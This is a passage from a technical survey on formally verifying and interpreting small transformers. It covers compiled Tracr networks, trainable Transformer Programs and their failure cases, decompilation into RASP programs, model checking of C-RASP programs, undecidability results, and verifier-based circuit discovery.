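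They also trained ordinary transformers on 500,000 examples of the same reasoning. On puzzles within the size range seen in training, the models gave the right final answer at least 99% of the time, even when the puzzles were generated differently, but their reasoning was less reliable. One model answered 99.99% of a test set correctly, but only 89% of its solutions followed the rules at every step. Checking only the answers would have given good reason to think it was running the algorithm faithfully.

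Accuracy fell sharply on puzzles with more variables than those in training. Pan and colleagues consider this consistent with their theorem, in which the network size that is sufficient grows with the size of the puzzle. But the theorem doesn't show that a smaller network must fail, or that these trained networks failed because they were too small.

### Making compiled networks resemble trained ones

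Most of the weights in a Tracr network are zero, and each variable has its own directions, whereas trained networks pack many variables into overlapping directions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more realistic by training a single matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights frozen. They trained the matrix so that the compressed network would match both the original's answers and its values at every layer.

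The program for the fraction of x's needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions to perform as well as it did before compression. The compression mostly kept `is_x` and `frac_prevs` separate and discarded the directions for the letters a, b and c, which the program never uses.

The compressed sorting network was almost perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's (1 would mean they point in the same direction). The original stores each number's target position as a category, while the compressed network seems to store it as a single numerical quantity, even though the training penalised such changes. Lindner and colleagues conclude that the compiler's labels no longer exactly describe the network. The correctness argument also fails, because it relied on each variable having its own direction. A new proof would have to bound the interference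 between variables, as for any trained network.

Gupta and colleagues instead trained new networks from scratch to match compiled ones. They run the new network on one input but replace one internal value with its value from another input, and make the same swap in the Tracr network. Training rewards matching outputs, but parts of the new network outside the intended circuit can still influence its output. A stricter version also swaps values in those parts and penalises any change in the output.

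The method produced 85 small transformers based on Tracr programs, plus one based on a circuit from GPT-2. In the example shown, the weights are distributed much like those of an ordinary trained network. The main 16 networks were trained until they passed every swap test on a validation set of randomly sampled inputs.

These tests are much more demanding than checking answers, but they are not proofs. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the parts outside the circuit might affect the output on inputs unlike those in training. Setting those parts to zero also changed some answers, which might mean that the intended circuits aren't quite the real ones. However, many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can put a network in a state it would never normally reach.

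Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, applied the technique more widely. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count to find duplicates. For each program they generated 100 networks intended to keep the same algorithm, and all 600 reached at least 96% accuracy. Any network that makes mistakes differs from its program on at least one input.

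The six programs also show a limit of agreement proofs. They all compute the same function, so proving that a network agrees with one of them proves that it agrees with the other five. Such a proof would establish that the network's outputs are correct, but not whether it sorts or counts to produce them.

### What compiled networks can show about learned ones

A compiled network proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them. Lindner and colleagues expect that compiled models will always be simpler than real ones, and think anyone is unlikely to compile a full language model. RASP produces definite outputs, while parts of a language model often make some words more or less likely. RASP's selectors are also all-or-nothing, whereas some of the networks that find the largest number split their attention 53% to 47%.

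Known algorithms are most useful for testing the tools that look for unknown ones. Earlier comparisons of two automatic methods for finding circuits used circuits that people had identified by hand, and they didn't show which method was better. On Gupta and colleagues' networks, one method was clearly better, but the training may have favoured it. The other method relies on gradients, which measure how small changes affect the output, and these were unusually small in networks trained to pass every swap test.

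Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as a minimum bar for an interpretability tool, since the tool might rely on their tidy structure. They add that a method might also fail on compiled models because it depends on features that only real models have. The first warning applies equally to verification. A proof method that works on a Tracr network can rely on scores 50 or 100 apart and variables that never overlap. To use it on a trained network, one would first have to prove that the network has properties close enough to these for the method to work.

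## Transformers trained to become readable programs

A Tracr network keeps its variables separate and selects positions cleanly because the compiler builds it that way. Training can produce the same structure if researchers constrain the network to it. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) introduces transformers with such constraints, called Transformer Programs. They learn from examples like any other transformer, and a script then converts them into Python.

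A Transformer Program's Python performs the same operations as the finished network, component by component, so the two should agree on every input. MIPS had to infer a program from a recurrent network's behaviour, so only tests supported the claim that the program and the network agree. A Transformer Program still has to be proved correct, and training often fails to produce a discrete network that does the task.

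### Named variables and matching rules

The residual stream of a Transformer Program is a list of named variables. It starts with the token and the position, and each component adds one new variable in its own slot, so variables are never mixed or overwritten.

An attention head learns which variables to use as its query, key and value. It also learns a matching rule that pairs each possible query value with exactly one key value. At every position, the head copies the value from the nearest position whose key matches the query. If no key matches, it reads the start marker.

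One of the tasks is to read a string such as a1b2b2a and output the number that followed the last letter when it appeared before, which here is 1. The trained program uses two heads:

1. The first head pairs each position with the one before it and copies the token there. The position of the 1 now also stores an "a".
2. The second head pairs the current letter with a position that stores the same letter, and copies the token at that position. For the final "a", this is the 1.

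A second type of head counts the matching positions instead of copying from one of them. The ReLU layers each read two variables and output one. Since each variable has only a few possible values, the conversion script runs each layer on every pair of values and writes the results as a lookup table. With eight values per variable, the table has 64 entries.

One part, the final classifier, stays continuous. It gives every variable a real-valued weight for each possible answer, adds up the weights and picks the answer with the highest total. The Python program loads these weights from a file and does the same calculation.

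### The soft model, the hard model and the Python

As in logic-gate networks, each choice is a softmax mixture during training, here with some random noise added. A head that will eventually read one variable starts by reading a weighted blend of all of them. The options' scores are divided by a temperature before the softmax, so lowering the temperature sharpens the choice. Friedman and colleagues lowered it from 3 to 0.01 during training. Ignoring the noise, two options with scores of 1 and 0.7 get shares of 52% and 48% at a temperature of 3. At 0.1 the shares are 95% and 5%, and at 0.01 the second option's share is almost zero.

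A single training run therefore yields three objects that are easy to confuse:

- The soft model is the one that training adjusts, and its components work with mixtures.
- The hard model is the same network with each mixture replaced by its largest option.
- The extracted program is the hard model written out in Python.

A proof about the program should carry over to the hard model if the conversion script has no bugs and both versions round the classifier's sums the same way. It doesn't carry over to the soft model.

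Friedman and colleagues trained programs for seven small tasks, with inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. On five of them, the best program got more than 99% of output tokens right. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, and in the hardest setting the gap exceeded 50 percentage points.

At least part of this gap comes from training, which can miss solutions that the restrictions allow. For reversing a string, Friedman and colleagues wrote down a correct solution with two layers and one head in each, which works at any length the model can represent. Training failed to find it on strings of up to 16 tokens, where three runs from random starting points got only about 24% of tokens right. When the researchers set the attention choices and the ReLU layer's inputs by hand, training learned the rest, and the three runs reached 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%. When they set all of these by hand except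 the second head's matching rule, which started at random, no run did better than about 40%.

### Scoring whole answers

In October 2026, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke published a much stricter test of these programs, *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*. They trained 2,160 models on nine tasks. Seven tasks came from Friedman and colleagues. The other two, adding numbers of one or two digits with and without hints, came from *Learning Transformer Programs even better* by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues. In the version with hints, a letter before each digit marks its place.

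Earlier work had scored each output token separately. Lee and colleagues also counted how often the whole answer was right, because a single wrong digit makes a sum wrong. The table gives figures for selected best models, not averages.

| Task | Tokens right | Whole answers right | Whole answers right after changes to training | Failure still found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Histogram (how often each value occurs) | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
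| Sorting | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Reversal | 99.96% | 99.79% | 99.79% | Yes |
| Brackets, one type | 99.89% | 98.60% | 98.60% | Yes |
| Brackets, two types | 99.35% | 95.75% | 96.50% | Yes |
| Double histogram | 98.41% | 97.45% | 100% | No |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% | 57.60% | Yes |
| Addition | 75.12% | 2.73% | 76.30% | Yes |
| Addition with hints | 91.52% | 39.66% | 84.22% | Yes |

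The first addition model got three-quarters of its tokens right but almost none of its sums. The retrained one still answers 31 for 19 + 22, an error consistent with a missed carry. The improvement in ranking is hard to interpret because the later figure comes from a soft model and a test set with more ties.

To look for failures that the tests missed, Lee and colleagues used an existing tool that translates a hard model's weights and the task's specification into constraints for Z3. They accepted a counterexample only if the Python program also got that input wrong when they ran it. This rules out false alarms but not false proofs, because a faulty translation could cause the solver to miss a real error.

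### Seven copies of 4

The histogram program had a perfect score on its test set. It takes a list of one to seven values, each from 0 to 5, and for every position it should output how often the value at that position occurs in the list. For seven copies of 4, the correct answer is 7 at every position, but the solver found that the program answers 6.

The code shows why. One of its heads compares each 4 with every other token, finds seven matches and stores the correct count. But the classifier can only choose from a list of answers that stops at 6. The conversion script takes this list from the training data, which happened to contain none of the six inputs, out of 335,922 possible ones, that have seven equal values. With that list, no weights could have made the program right on those six inputs.

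Lee and colleagues ran another histogram model, of the same size but from a different random seed, on every possible input, and it failed on 42. It failed on all six inputs with seven equal values and on 36 of the 216 in which some value occurs six times, even though 6 was among its labels. A random sample of 2,000 inputs would miss all 42 about 78% of the time.

The researchers then retrained five models with many more examples of large counts. All five gave the right answer on all 335,922 inputs, which is a proof by enumeration about the hard neural networks themselves. The proof didn't need Z3, although the researchers had used the counterexamples to decide what to add to the training data.

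The repaired program isn't quite what a programmer would write. For seven copies of 4, it gets a count of 7 at each position, then adds those counts to get 49. The count alone would put the answer 6 about 16 points ahead of 7, but the sum puts 7 about 90 points ahead of 6. After the classifier adds everything else, the final scores are 67.8 for 7 and 54.4 for 6.

Sorting was harder to repair. Given six 3s, the original program returns one 1 and five 3s. Training on more lists of repeated values fixed the errors on lists of six equal values, but raised the average number of failures from 11 to 48 out of 19,530 inputs. After about 30 retraining runs with various mixtures of data, one model sorted every input correctly. That model is proved correct on its domain, but the training method doesn't reliably produce correct models.

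### What the move to discrete choices costs

Accuracy can fall sharply when the mixtures become single choices. After 71 of its 500 rounds of training, one addition model got 90.50% of whole answers right while it still used mixtures. The program that Lee and colleagues extracted from that checkpoint got 14.16% right.

The soft model also had to output the correct filler tokens in unused positions, while the Python program was scored only on the digits of the answer. The program's scoring was slightly more lenient, so the difference can't explain the drop. A better explanation is that the checkpoint was far from discrete. If the temperature followed the usual schedule, it was still about 1.3 then, and two options with scores of 1 and 0.7 would have had shares of 56% and 44%. Later components had learned to use such blends, and the extraction removed the smaller part of each.

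Waiting until the temperature has fallen avoids this sudden loss, but scores can still fall as the mixtures sharpen. The same run ended at 56.12% because the network had to relearn the task during sharpening and only partly did. On the double histogram task, all five retrained models peaked above 99.89% while their mixtures were soft, and their final scores were 100%, 97%, 92%, 77% and 32%.

Logic-gate networks lose accuracy in the same way. Adding random noise during training nearly eliminated the drop in those networks, but Transformer Programs already train with such noise. In *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025) tried to ease the transition by gradually replacing softmax with sparsemax, a related function that can set small shares to exactly zero. Together with more flexible attention, this raised token accuracy on the double histogram from 66.78% to 91.81%.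 But Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40% with the original method, so part of the gain may reflect a weak baseline. When Lee and colleagues implemented these changes for ranking by frequency, average token accuracy fell from 81.8% to 65.0%.

### Where checking and reading stop

Z3 could verify the double histogram program only on short inputs. It took 5,923 seconds (about 100 minutes) to rule out errors on inputs of total length seven, which consist of a start marker and six values. There are 46,656 such inputs, so Z3 averaged about an eighth of a second per input, which is no obvious improvement on running the program on all of them. At length eight, it hadn't finished after eight hours. The researchers then ran the Python program on all 279,936 inputs of that length and found no errors. That check doesn't cover lists with one more value, which were also in the model's training data.

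The solver's difficulty fits the results for binarised networks, where simple units mattered more than discreteness. A proof about these programs doesn't have to bound mixtures or leaking attention, but Z3 still has to work through hundreds of lookups and then a classifier that adds up decimals from all of them.

Someone who understood the algorithm could perhaps find a shorter proof that the program is correct, as with the repeated block in binary addition, but the programs are hard to understand. Friedman and colleagues' best programs were 160 to 892 lines long even after automatic pruning. In a sorting program of about 300 lines, they found a collection of rules of thumb. For example, one head attends to a 1 when filling early positions and to a 4 when filling later ones, and adjusts the scores slightly based on the result. Oosterlaar and colleagues, who were new to RASP, found the programs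 too difficult to follow on a large scale.

Two programs for ranking by frequency were longer still, at 2,145 and 2,022 lines, with 96 attention heads and lookup tables each. Lee and colleagues traced one error through each program. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the first program should output 4, 3, 1 but outputs 4, 4, 1. For the second place, most of the program scores 3 slightly above 4, by 15.89 to 15.80. One head then correctly counts four 4s, and the classifier subtracts 8.58 from the score of 3 but only 1.45 from the score of 4. The second program, which they had trained on different data, outputs 4, 1, 1, and again a correct count leads the classifier to the wrong answer.

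That is a full explanation of one mistake, which would be much harder to get from an ordinary transformer. But Lee and colleagues could not recover the algorithm that either program uses to rank values, and the programs may not have one that is shorter than their code.

The language itself tends to make programs long. A matching rule pairs each value with one other value, so it can't directly express "less than", which sorting and ranking need. Lee and colleagues wrote correct programs by hand to see what the tasks require. Their ranking program uses a lookup table that grows roughly as N^V, for inputs of length N with V possible values. Their addition program needs two more layers than the numbers have digits. Shorter solutions may exist.

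In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) search directly for C-RASP programs that fit a set of examples, without using a neural network. They can then check these programs with standard software verifiers.

### The Discrete Transformer

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aimed for programs that a person can read. Their Discrete Transformer also keeps its variables separate and lowers a temperature, and it borrows the switch to sparsemax from Lai-Dang and colleagues. But its variables are single numbers rather than categories. Attention can only copy a number from one position to another. Very small networks, which each take two numbers and output one, do the rest of the computation, and a weighted sum at the end produces the answer.

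The conversion to code is also different. Instead of writing out every component exactly, Zhang and colleagues guess a short description of each and test it on data:

1. They check whether a head nearly always reads the position a fixed distance back, or the largest or smallest of the last few numbers.
2. They record the inputs and outputs of each small network and use a program called PySR to search for a short formula that fits them.
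3. They drop variables with very small weights in the final sum, and substitute the formulas into one another until only the inputs remain.

One task is to output 1 if exactly one of the last two bits is 1. Write x for the current bit and y for the previous one. The extracted code copies y, computes

v = 3.57(x − 0.41)(y − 0.41) − 0.61

and outputs −0.56v + 0.17x + 0.17y. Multiplied out, this is very nearly x + y − 2xy, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. With the printed coefficients, the four possible inputs give 0.006, 0.995, 0.995 and −0.014, which round to the right answers. Checking four cases therefore proves that the program is correct.

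Zhang and colleagues tested 29 tasks, most of them from the MIPS benchmark. They left out tasks whose rule PySR's basic operators can't express, so their success rate isn't comparable with MIPS's. On 20 of the 24 tasks with whole-number answers, the extracted programs had a test accuracy of 1.00 (to two decimal places) after each output was rounded to the nearest whole number. The 20 include running totals, maximums of two numbers and addition modulo 3. The other five tasks involve continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't handle. The programs' errors on these were small.

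The failures were division by 3 in binary (67% accuracy), the motion of a particle in a magnetic field (2%), balanced parentheses (98%) and binary addition (99%). An addition program that is right 99% of the time can't be proved correct. The older method, MIPS, had extracted an adder that Dafny could prove correct, so it gave the better starting point for a proof on this task.

Zhang and colleagues had less trouble moving to discrete choices than Lee and colleagues did, possibly because they used simpler tasks and networks with only one or two layers. The soft model's error fell first, and the gap between the soft and hard models closed somewhat later, as the temperature dropped.

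They don't prove anything about the programs or the networks. The only evidence that a program matches its network comes from test data, and the two could differ more than in a Transformer Program because the formulas are fitted. In the example with two bits, the formula contains a product, which a small ReLU network can't compute exactly over a continuous range. The formula and the network need to match only at the four possible inputs, but a formula for continuous quantities would need an error bound over the whole range.

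The extracted programs can also be less general than they look. All inputs had ten entries, and the network writes its outputs after them. The program for running totals adds the last total to the number nine positions back, which is the next input only if the list has ten entries. In a list of five, it would read the wrong position. The program therefore cannot be proved correct for all list lengths, whereas induction gives such a proof for the MIPS adder.

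Proving agreement at length ten looks more feasible. Each small network has only two inputs, so it would be easy to check with the verifiers that handled ACAS Xu. It would be harder to show that every attention head attends to the intended position on all inputs, not just those in the validation set. For tasks on ten bits, there are only 1,024 inputs, so running the network on all of them would prove agreement.

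## Ordinary transformers decompiled into programs

A Transformer Program converts easily into Python because its designers restricted the network before training. In an ordinary transformer, variables overlap in the residual stream and attention is soft, so researchers have to recover a program after training. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does this automatically for small transformers built like GPT-2. Separately, Jiang and colleagues can prove theorems about programs in C-RASP, the counting language, for inputs of every length. There is still no proof that a recovered program agrees with its network.

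### From weights to a very long program, then a short one

Huang and colleagues translate the network into a dialect called D-RASP, which keeps softmax attention. A program starts with two variables, the token and the position. The translation then gives each path that information takes to later layers, such as "token, then attention head 1", its own variable, so quantities that the network adds together in the residual stream stay separate in the program.

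For a network with one layer and one head, the program has 13 lines. Four compute attention scores, one for each combination of query and key, either of which can be a token or a position. Two use the summed scores to average the tokens and the positions. One runs the small network that follows attention, five turn the variables into logits, and the last adds up the logits and makes the prediction. The matrices in these lines are products of the trained weight matrices.

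The program's length grows exponentially with the number of layers. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a one-layer network with four heads gives 56 lines, and a four-layer one gives 16,201,616. Huang and colleagues therefore prune the network by attaching a switch to each connection and training the switches to turn off as many connections as possible while keeping the outputs close to the original's. They then try to replace the remaining matrices and small networks with simple named operations, such as "query equals key". Both programs shrank to the same three lines, which compute how often each character occurs and output the most frequent one.

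Only the first step, the translation, comes with a theorem, and the translation is exact only if layer normalisation would give the same results when dividing by a constant.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Translating the network into D-RASP | Theorem, if layer normalisation is exactly linear |
| Replacing layer normalisation with a linear version | Measured match |
| Pruning | Measured match |
| Substituting named operations | Measured match |
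| Interpreting whatever has no named operation | A person inspects examples |

The match is the share of random test inputs on which the program and the network make the same prediction at every position that counts. Huang and colleagues call a decompilation successful if the match is at least 90%. That threshold is reasonable for finding out roughly what a network does, but any match below 100% means the program and the network disagree on at least one test input, so they can't be proved to agree on all of them.

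### Which networks gave short programs

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Theoretical work in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) had linked success on longer inputs to the existence of a C-RASP program for the task, so the team expected to find short programs mainly in networks that cope with longer inputs. The table covers the best network for each task, and "coped" means at least 90% accuracy on the longest inputs.

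| Tasks | Coped with longer inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not cope | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The eight algorithmic successes included sorting, counting from one number to another and copying a string without repeated tokens. The three failures were copying with repeats, parity and binary addition. The addition network got only half of its sums right even at the lengths it was trained on, so there was no correct algorithm to recover. MIPS did recover addition from a recurrent network. For the five languages where the network performed well but decompilation failed, no linear replacement for layer normalisation matched the network closely enough.

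The relationship between handling longer inputs and being decompilable is weaker across random seeds. On one copying task, all ten networks handled longer inputs, but only seven could be decompiled. On a task that interleaves three majority votes, none of the ten handled longer inputs, yet two could be decompiled.

The relationship is also partly a result of the test, which requires the program to match the network on long inputs, where a network that performs poorly may behave erratically. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but poor on the longest inputs. When they required a match only up to 50 tokens, three of the six could be decompiled. The other three still couldn't be, so erratic behaviour on long inputs isn't the whole explanation.

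### A recovered program for nested brackets

One network learned strings of balanced brackets, with *a* for opening and *b* for closing, nested at most four deep. After each symbol it says which symbols may come next. This is the entire recovered program, with the variables renamed:

```
shares  = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
scores  = element_wise_op(shares)
logits  = project(inp=scores, op=(inp==out))
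allowed = sigmoid(logits)
```

The first line has no attention scores, so it attends equally to every position so far. The result is three shares: the fractions of positions that hold an *a*, a *b* and the start marker. The second line runs a small neural network on these shares. The last two lines allow each symbol whose score is positive.

Huang and colleagues interpret the second line as three rules. Another *a* is allowed if the share of *a* minus the share of *b* is less than four times the start marker's share. A *b* is allowed if *a* has the larger share, and the string may end if the two shares are equal. The start marker occurs once, so its share equals that of a single bracket.

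| String so far | Share of start, *a*, *b* | Allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| aab | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | *a* or *b* |
| aaaa | 1/5, 4/5, 0 | *b* |
| aabb | 1/5, 2/5, 2/5 | *a* or end |

The rules are correct for strings of any length, because the nesting depth is the number of *a*'s minus the number of *b*'s. But the program contains a small neural network instead of the rules, and Huang and colleagues show its behaviour on only 11 sample inputs.

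A more thorough check would be easy, because the shares depend only on how many *a*'s and *b*'s there are. There are more than 10^35 valid strings of up to 150 symbols, including unfinished ones, but only 374 combinations of the two counts occur in them. Running the second line on all 374 combinations would show whether the program is correct on every one of those strings.

That would still be a proof about the program. The original network was correct on only 98.3% of test strings between 101 and 150 symbols, so it can't agree with a correct program over that whole range. Its measured accuracy on shorter strings was 100.0%, so agreement up to 100 symbols might be provable.

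### Checking a counting program at every length

Jiang and colleagues verify C-RASP programs by translating them into Lustre, a language for embedded software, and running the model checker Kind 2 on the result. Kind 2 tries to prove that a condition holds at every step of every possible run, or to find a run that violates it.

Their main example is balanced brackets with no limit on nesting. It uses the method of the C-RASP program described earlier. In Lustre, with an input of 0 for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one, this becomes roughly:

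```
opened     = (0 -> pre(opened)) + (if input = 0 then 1 else 0)
closed     = (0 -> pre(closed)) + (if input = 1 then 1 else 0)
violation  = opened < closed
violations = (0 -> pre(violations)) + (if violation then 1 else 0)
accept     = (violations = 0) and (opened = closed)
```

Each variable has one value per input symbol. The expression `pre(opened)` is the previous value of `opened`, and `0 ->` supplies a 0 at the first step, when there is no previous value. Each step depends only on the previous step and the current symbol, which makes induction possible.

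To prove by induction that every accepted string has even length, we need the extra fact that `opened` plus `closed` equals the number of symbols read. Without it, the induction fails, because the even length of earlier accepted strings doesn't imply that the next one is even. The extra fact is true after the first symbol, and each further symbol adds 1 to both sides. An accepted string has equal counts, so its length is twice the number of opening brackets. A solver can check both steps of the induction without knowing the string's length, but the extra fact has to be found first.

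Jiang and colleagues also give a condition that fails: whenever three closing brackets have appeared, the string so far is balanced. It holds for `[][][]`, but `]]]` is a counterexample. To compare two programs, they run both on the same input and require the same final answer.

They used this to shorten programs. A random search starts from a correct program and proposes a smaller one. Kind 2 then checks whether the two are equivalent, and any counterexample becomes a new example for the search. This worked for 15 of 18 languages within a 300-second limit. For balanced brackets, searching from examples alone had produced a program with 99.5% test accuracy. With Kind 2's counterexamples, the search found a provably equivalent program after 21 rounds, which took 28 seconds of searching and 42 seconds of checking. A second task, finding a program that fits a set of examples and accepts only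 strings that a partial specification permits, succeeded for 11 of the 18 languages. Brackets with nesting limits of 3 and 12 failed on both tasks, but the results don't show whether the search or the checker caused these failures.

A proof of equivalence doesn't show that the program used as the specification is correct. Jiang and colleagues' appendix describes one language as the strings with at least one *a*, but the program printed for it accepts strings with at least one *b*. If this isn't a misprint, Kind 2 would have certified programs for the wrong language.

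None of these programs came from a network's weights. People wrote them, or the search found them.

### Why no checker can always answer

Kind 2 may run indefinitely without finding a proof or a counterexample, and no tool could avoid this entirely. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary C-RASP program accepts at least one string. This is true even if counts nest only two deep, as in the brackets program.

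The proof turns equations into programs. A string represents numbers by how often each letter occurs, so a program can require x + y = z by comparing counts. Multiplication needs a trick. The string for 2 × 3 = 6 is

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

with two x's, three y's and six z's. C-RASP counts from the start of the string, so it can't measure a single run of z's directly. But each run of capital Z's cancels the run of z's before it. The program can therefore require that at every y, the z's outnumber the Z's by the number of x's, and that at every Y, the two are equal.

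Combining such conditions gives a program that accepts only strings encoding a whole-number solution to a given polynomial equation. Deciding whether the program accepts any string would decide whether the equation has a solution, which no algorithm can do for all equations. A sound verifier for C-RASP therefore can't also be complete. Like the hardness results for ReLU networks, this has little bearing on whether any particular program can be verified.

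The problem becomes decidable if programs may compare counts only with fixed numbers, as in "at least five a's", and never with each other in a way that requires subtraction. Yang and colleagues show that if two such programs differ, they differ on some string whose length is at most exponential in their size. One could in principle try every string up to that length, but it can be enormous. For example, a very short program can accept only the string of exactly one billion a's, and no other string distinguishes it from a program that rejects everything. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) leaves open whether some class between this fragment and full C-RASP has manageable bounds.

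### Axioms for an interpretation

If agreement can't be proved, one can at least test it more thoroughly than by comparing final answers. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out what such tests should cover. They treat an interpretation as a program with one step for each part of the network. It comes with two translations, one that reads the network's internal numbers as symbols and one that turns symbols back into numbers. Four axioms must each hold on all but a small fraction ε of inputs:

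1. Running the program up to any step gives the symbols that one would read from the network at that point.
2. Each step on its own does too, if it starts from symbols read from the network just before.
3. Replacing the first several parts of the network with the program's steps leaves the final answer unchanged.
4. So does replacing any single part.

The second and fourth don't imply the others because errors can accumulate. Ten steps that each go wrong on 1% of inputs could together go wrong on 10%.

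They applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, the version of the 3-SAT puzzle with two options per clause. The network determines with 99.76% accuracy whether a puzzle with ten clauses and up to five variables has a solution. On their interpretation, the first layer reads the clauses, 34 units in the second layer test the puzzle against different assignments from the 32 possible combinations of true and false, and the network outputs "solvable" if any of these units is active.

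Palumbo and colleagues tried two descriptions of what the 34 units compute. In the simpler one, a unit is active if any assignment on its list solves the puzzle. The other uses decision trees, which also allow an assignment to make a unit less active. The simpler description got the pattern of active units wrong on up to 30.9% of puzzles, compared with 18.2% for the trees. But it predicted the network's final answer better, with an error of at most 0.29%, compared with 1.28%. Someone who compared only the final answers would have chosen the description that fits the network's internals less well.

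These figures are 95% upper confidence bounds, so the evidence is statistical. The first layer had no mismatches in 80,000 test puzzles, which puts its mismatch rate below about 1 in 27,000. With up to 10^20 possible puzzles, a rate below that bound could still mean quadrillions of mismatches. The bound also applies only to puzzles drawn the same way as the test set.

The results also depend on how one turns continuous values into symbols. Palumbo and colleagues tested the clock algorithm on a network that adds modulo 113. Program and network disagreed on every input when the researchers rounded the values in its second step to one decimal place, but on none when they counted values as equal if they had the same effect on the rest of the computation. For future work, they propose a much stricter axiom that would require compiling the program to reproduce the network's weights.

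### What would join the program to the network

Huang and colleagues partly connect D-RASP to Jiang and colleagues' verifier by proving that a restricted form of D-RASP can express exactly what C-RASP can. Programs in this form don't use positions, they round the result of every operation to a fixed number of bits, and their scores are logarithms of fractions. Softmax turns a score of log 2 into a weight of 2 and a score of 0 into a weight of 1. If each *a* scores log 2 and each *b* scores 0, then "*a* gets more than half the attention" means that twice the number of *a*'s exceeds the number of *b*'s, which C-RASP can check.

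Equal attention qualifies, because a score of 0 is log 1. Other trained scores don't quite fit, because *e* raised to a nonzero fraction is never a fraction, so one would have to adjust them slightly and bound the effect. The translation may also be huge, because it treats every possible rounded value separately, and three 8-bit shares have up to 16.8 million combinations. Still, translating the recovered brackets program and giving it to Kind 2 should be possible in principle.

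Verifying a program recovered from a transformer would prove a theorem about the program. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published proof that an ordinary trained transformer agrees with a program recovered from it. An overview in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) lists program recovery and formal guarantees as separate lines of work. Somani's result may be the closest, but it covers 1,280 prompts and an altered network.

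*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct way to convert a simplified one-layer transformer into a weighted automaton, which has a number on each transition. The automaton computes its output for a string by multiplying the numbers along each possible path and adding the results. The method fills in a table of the network's outputs, with a row for every beginning of up to θ symbols and a column for every ending of up to θ symbols. If r rows are enough to build all the others by adding and scaling, an automaton with r states matches the network exactly on strings of up to θ symbols. If the r rows only approximately reproduce the others, a theorem bounds the error.

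But filling in the table means running the network on every string of up to 2θ symbols, which is more work than proving agreement up to length θ by checking every input of up to θ symbols. The construction as printed also divides by the total attention weight twice, though leaving out the second division fixes this. Agarwal and colleagues haven't implemented the method, and they consider the exponential computation it requires a fundamental obstacle.

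For the brackets network, a proof based on the recovered program looks more promising, at least up to a fixed length. It would have to:

1. bound the error from treating layer normalisation as linear, over all valid strings,
2. bound the effect of everything that pruning removed, including the position embeddings,
3. bound how far the attention is from equal,
4. check that the second line of the program still gives the right answer for each combination of counts when its inputs are off by that much.

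The last step consists of a few hundred small problems of a kind ordinary verifiers handle well. The third step may be the hardest. Suppose that in a string with 75 *a*'s and 75 *b*'s, each *a* has an attention score 0.013 higher than each *b*. Each *a* then gets 1/75 more weight than each *b*, which adds up to one extra bracket. The network will treat the balanced string as unbalanced unless the rest of it corrects for this. With 1,500 symbols, a difference of 0.0013 is enough to cause the same error.

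Agreement at every length can't be proved for Huang and colleagues' networks, because they look up a learned embedding for each position and so can't process strings longer than their table of positions. A network without position embeddings could process them, but any fixed difference between its attention scores for *a* and *b* would eventually add up to an error of a whole bracket as strings got longer. A proof by induction would need exactly equal attention to *a* and *b*, or a later layer that corrects the error at every length.

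Rounding sets a more basic limit. Yang and colleagues consider transformers that round to a fixed number of bits everywhere, including inside attention, as real hardware does. An algorithm can decide whether two such transformers agree on inputs of every length, although it may have to check exponentially long strings. But these transformers can express only what the decidable fragment of C-RASP can, and that fragment can't recognise balanced brackets with unlimited nesting. Any such transformer, however well trained, must therefore differ from the correct brackets program on some string, so a true theorem that the two agree must set a maximum string length.

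## A quote-closing circuit in a GPT-2-size model

Short of proving that a whole transformer agrees with a recovered program, one can try to prove something about a single circuit.

Researchers usually find circuits by ablation. They test components one at a time and discard any whose removal barely changes the outputs on sample inputs. This shows only that the remaining circuit matches the network on those inputs.

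### Replacing the samples with a proof

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan use a verifier for the check instead. They join the full network and the candidate circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input. They use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance everywhere in a small region around each of three images. They leave a component out only if the proof succeeds.

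They tried this on four small image networks. The table compares the resulting circuits with ones found from samples alone. The fourth column gives the share of sample-based circuits that stay within the tolerance over the whole region.

| Network | Components | Circuit size, samples only | Of these, hold over the region | Circuit size, with proofs | Time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 34 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
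| Small photographs | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

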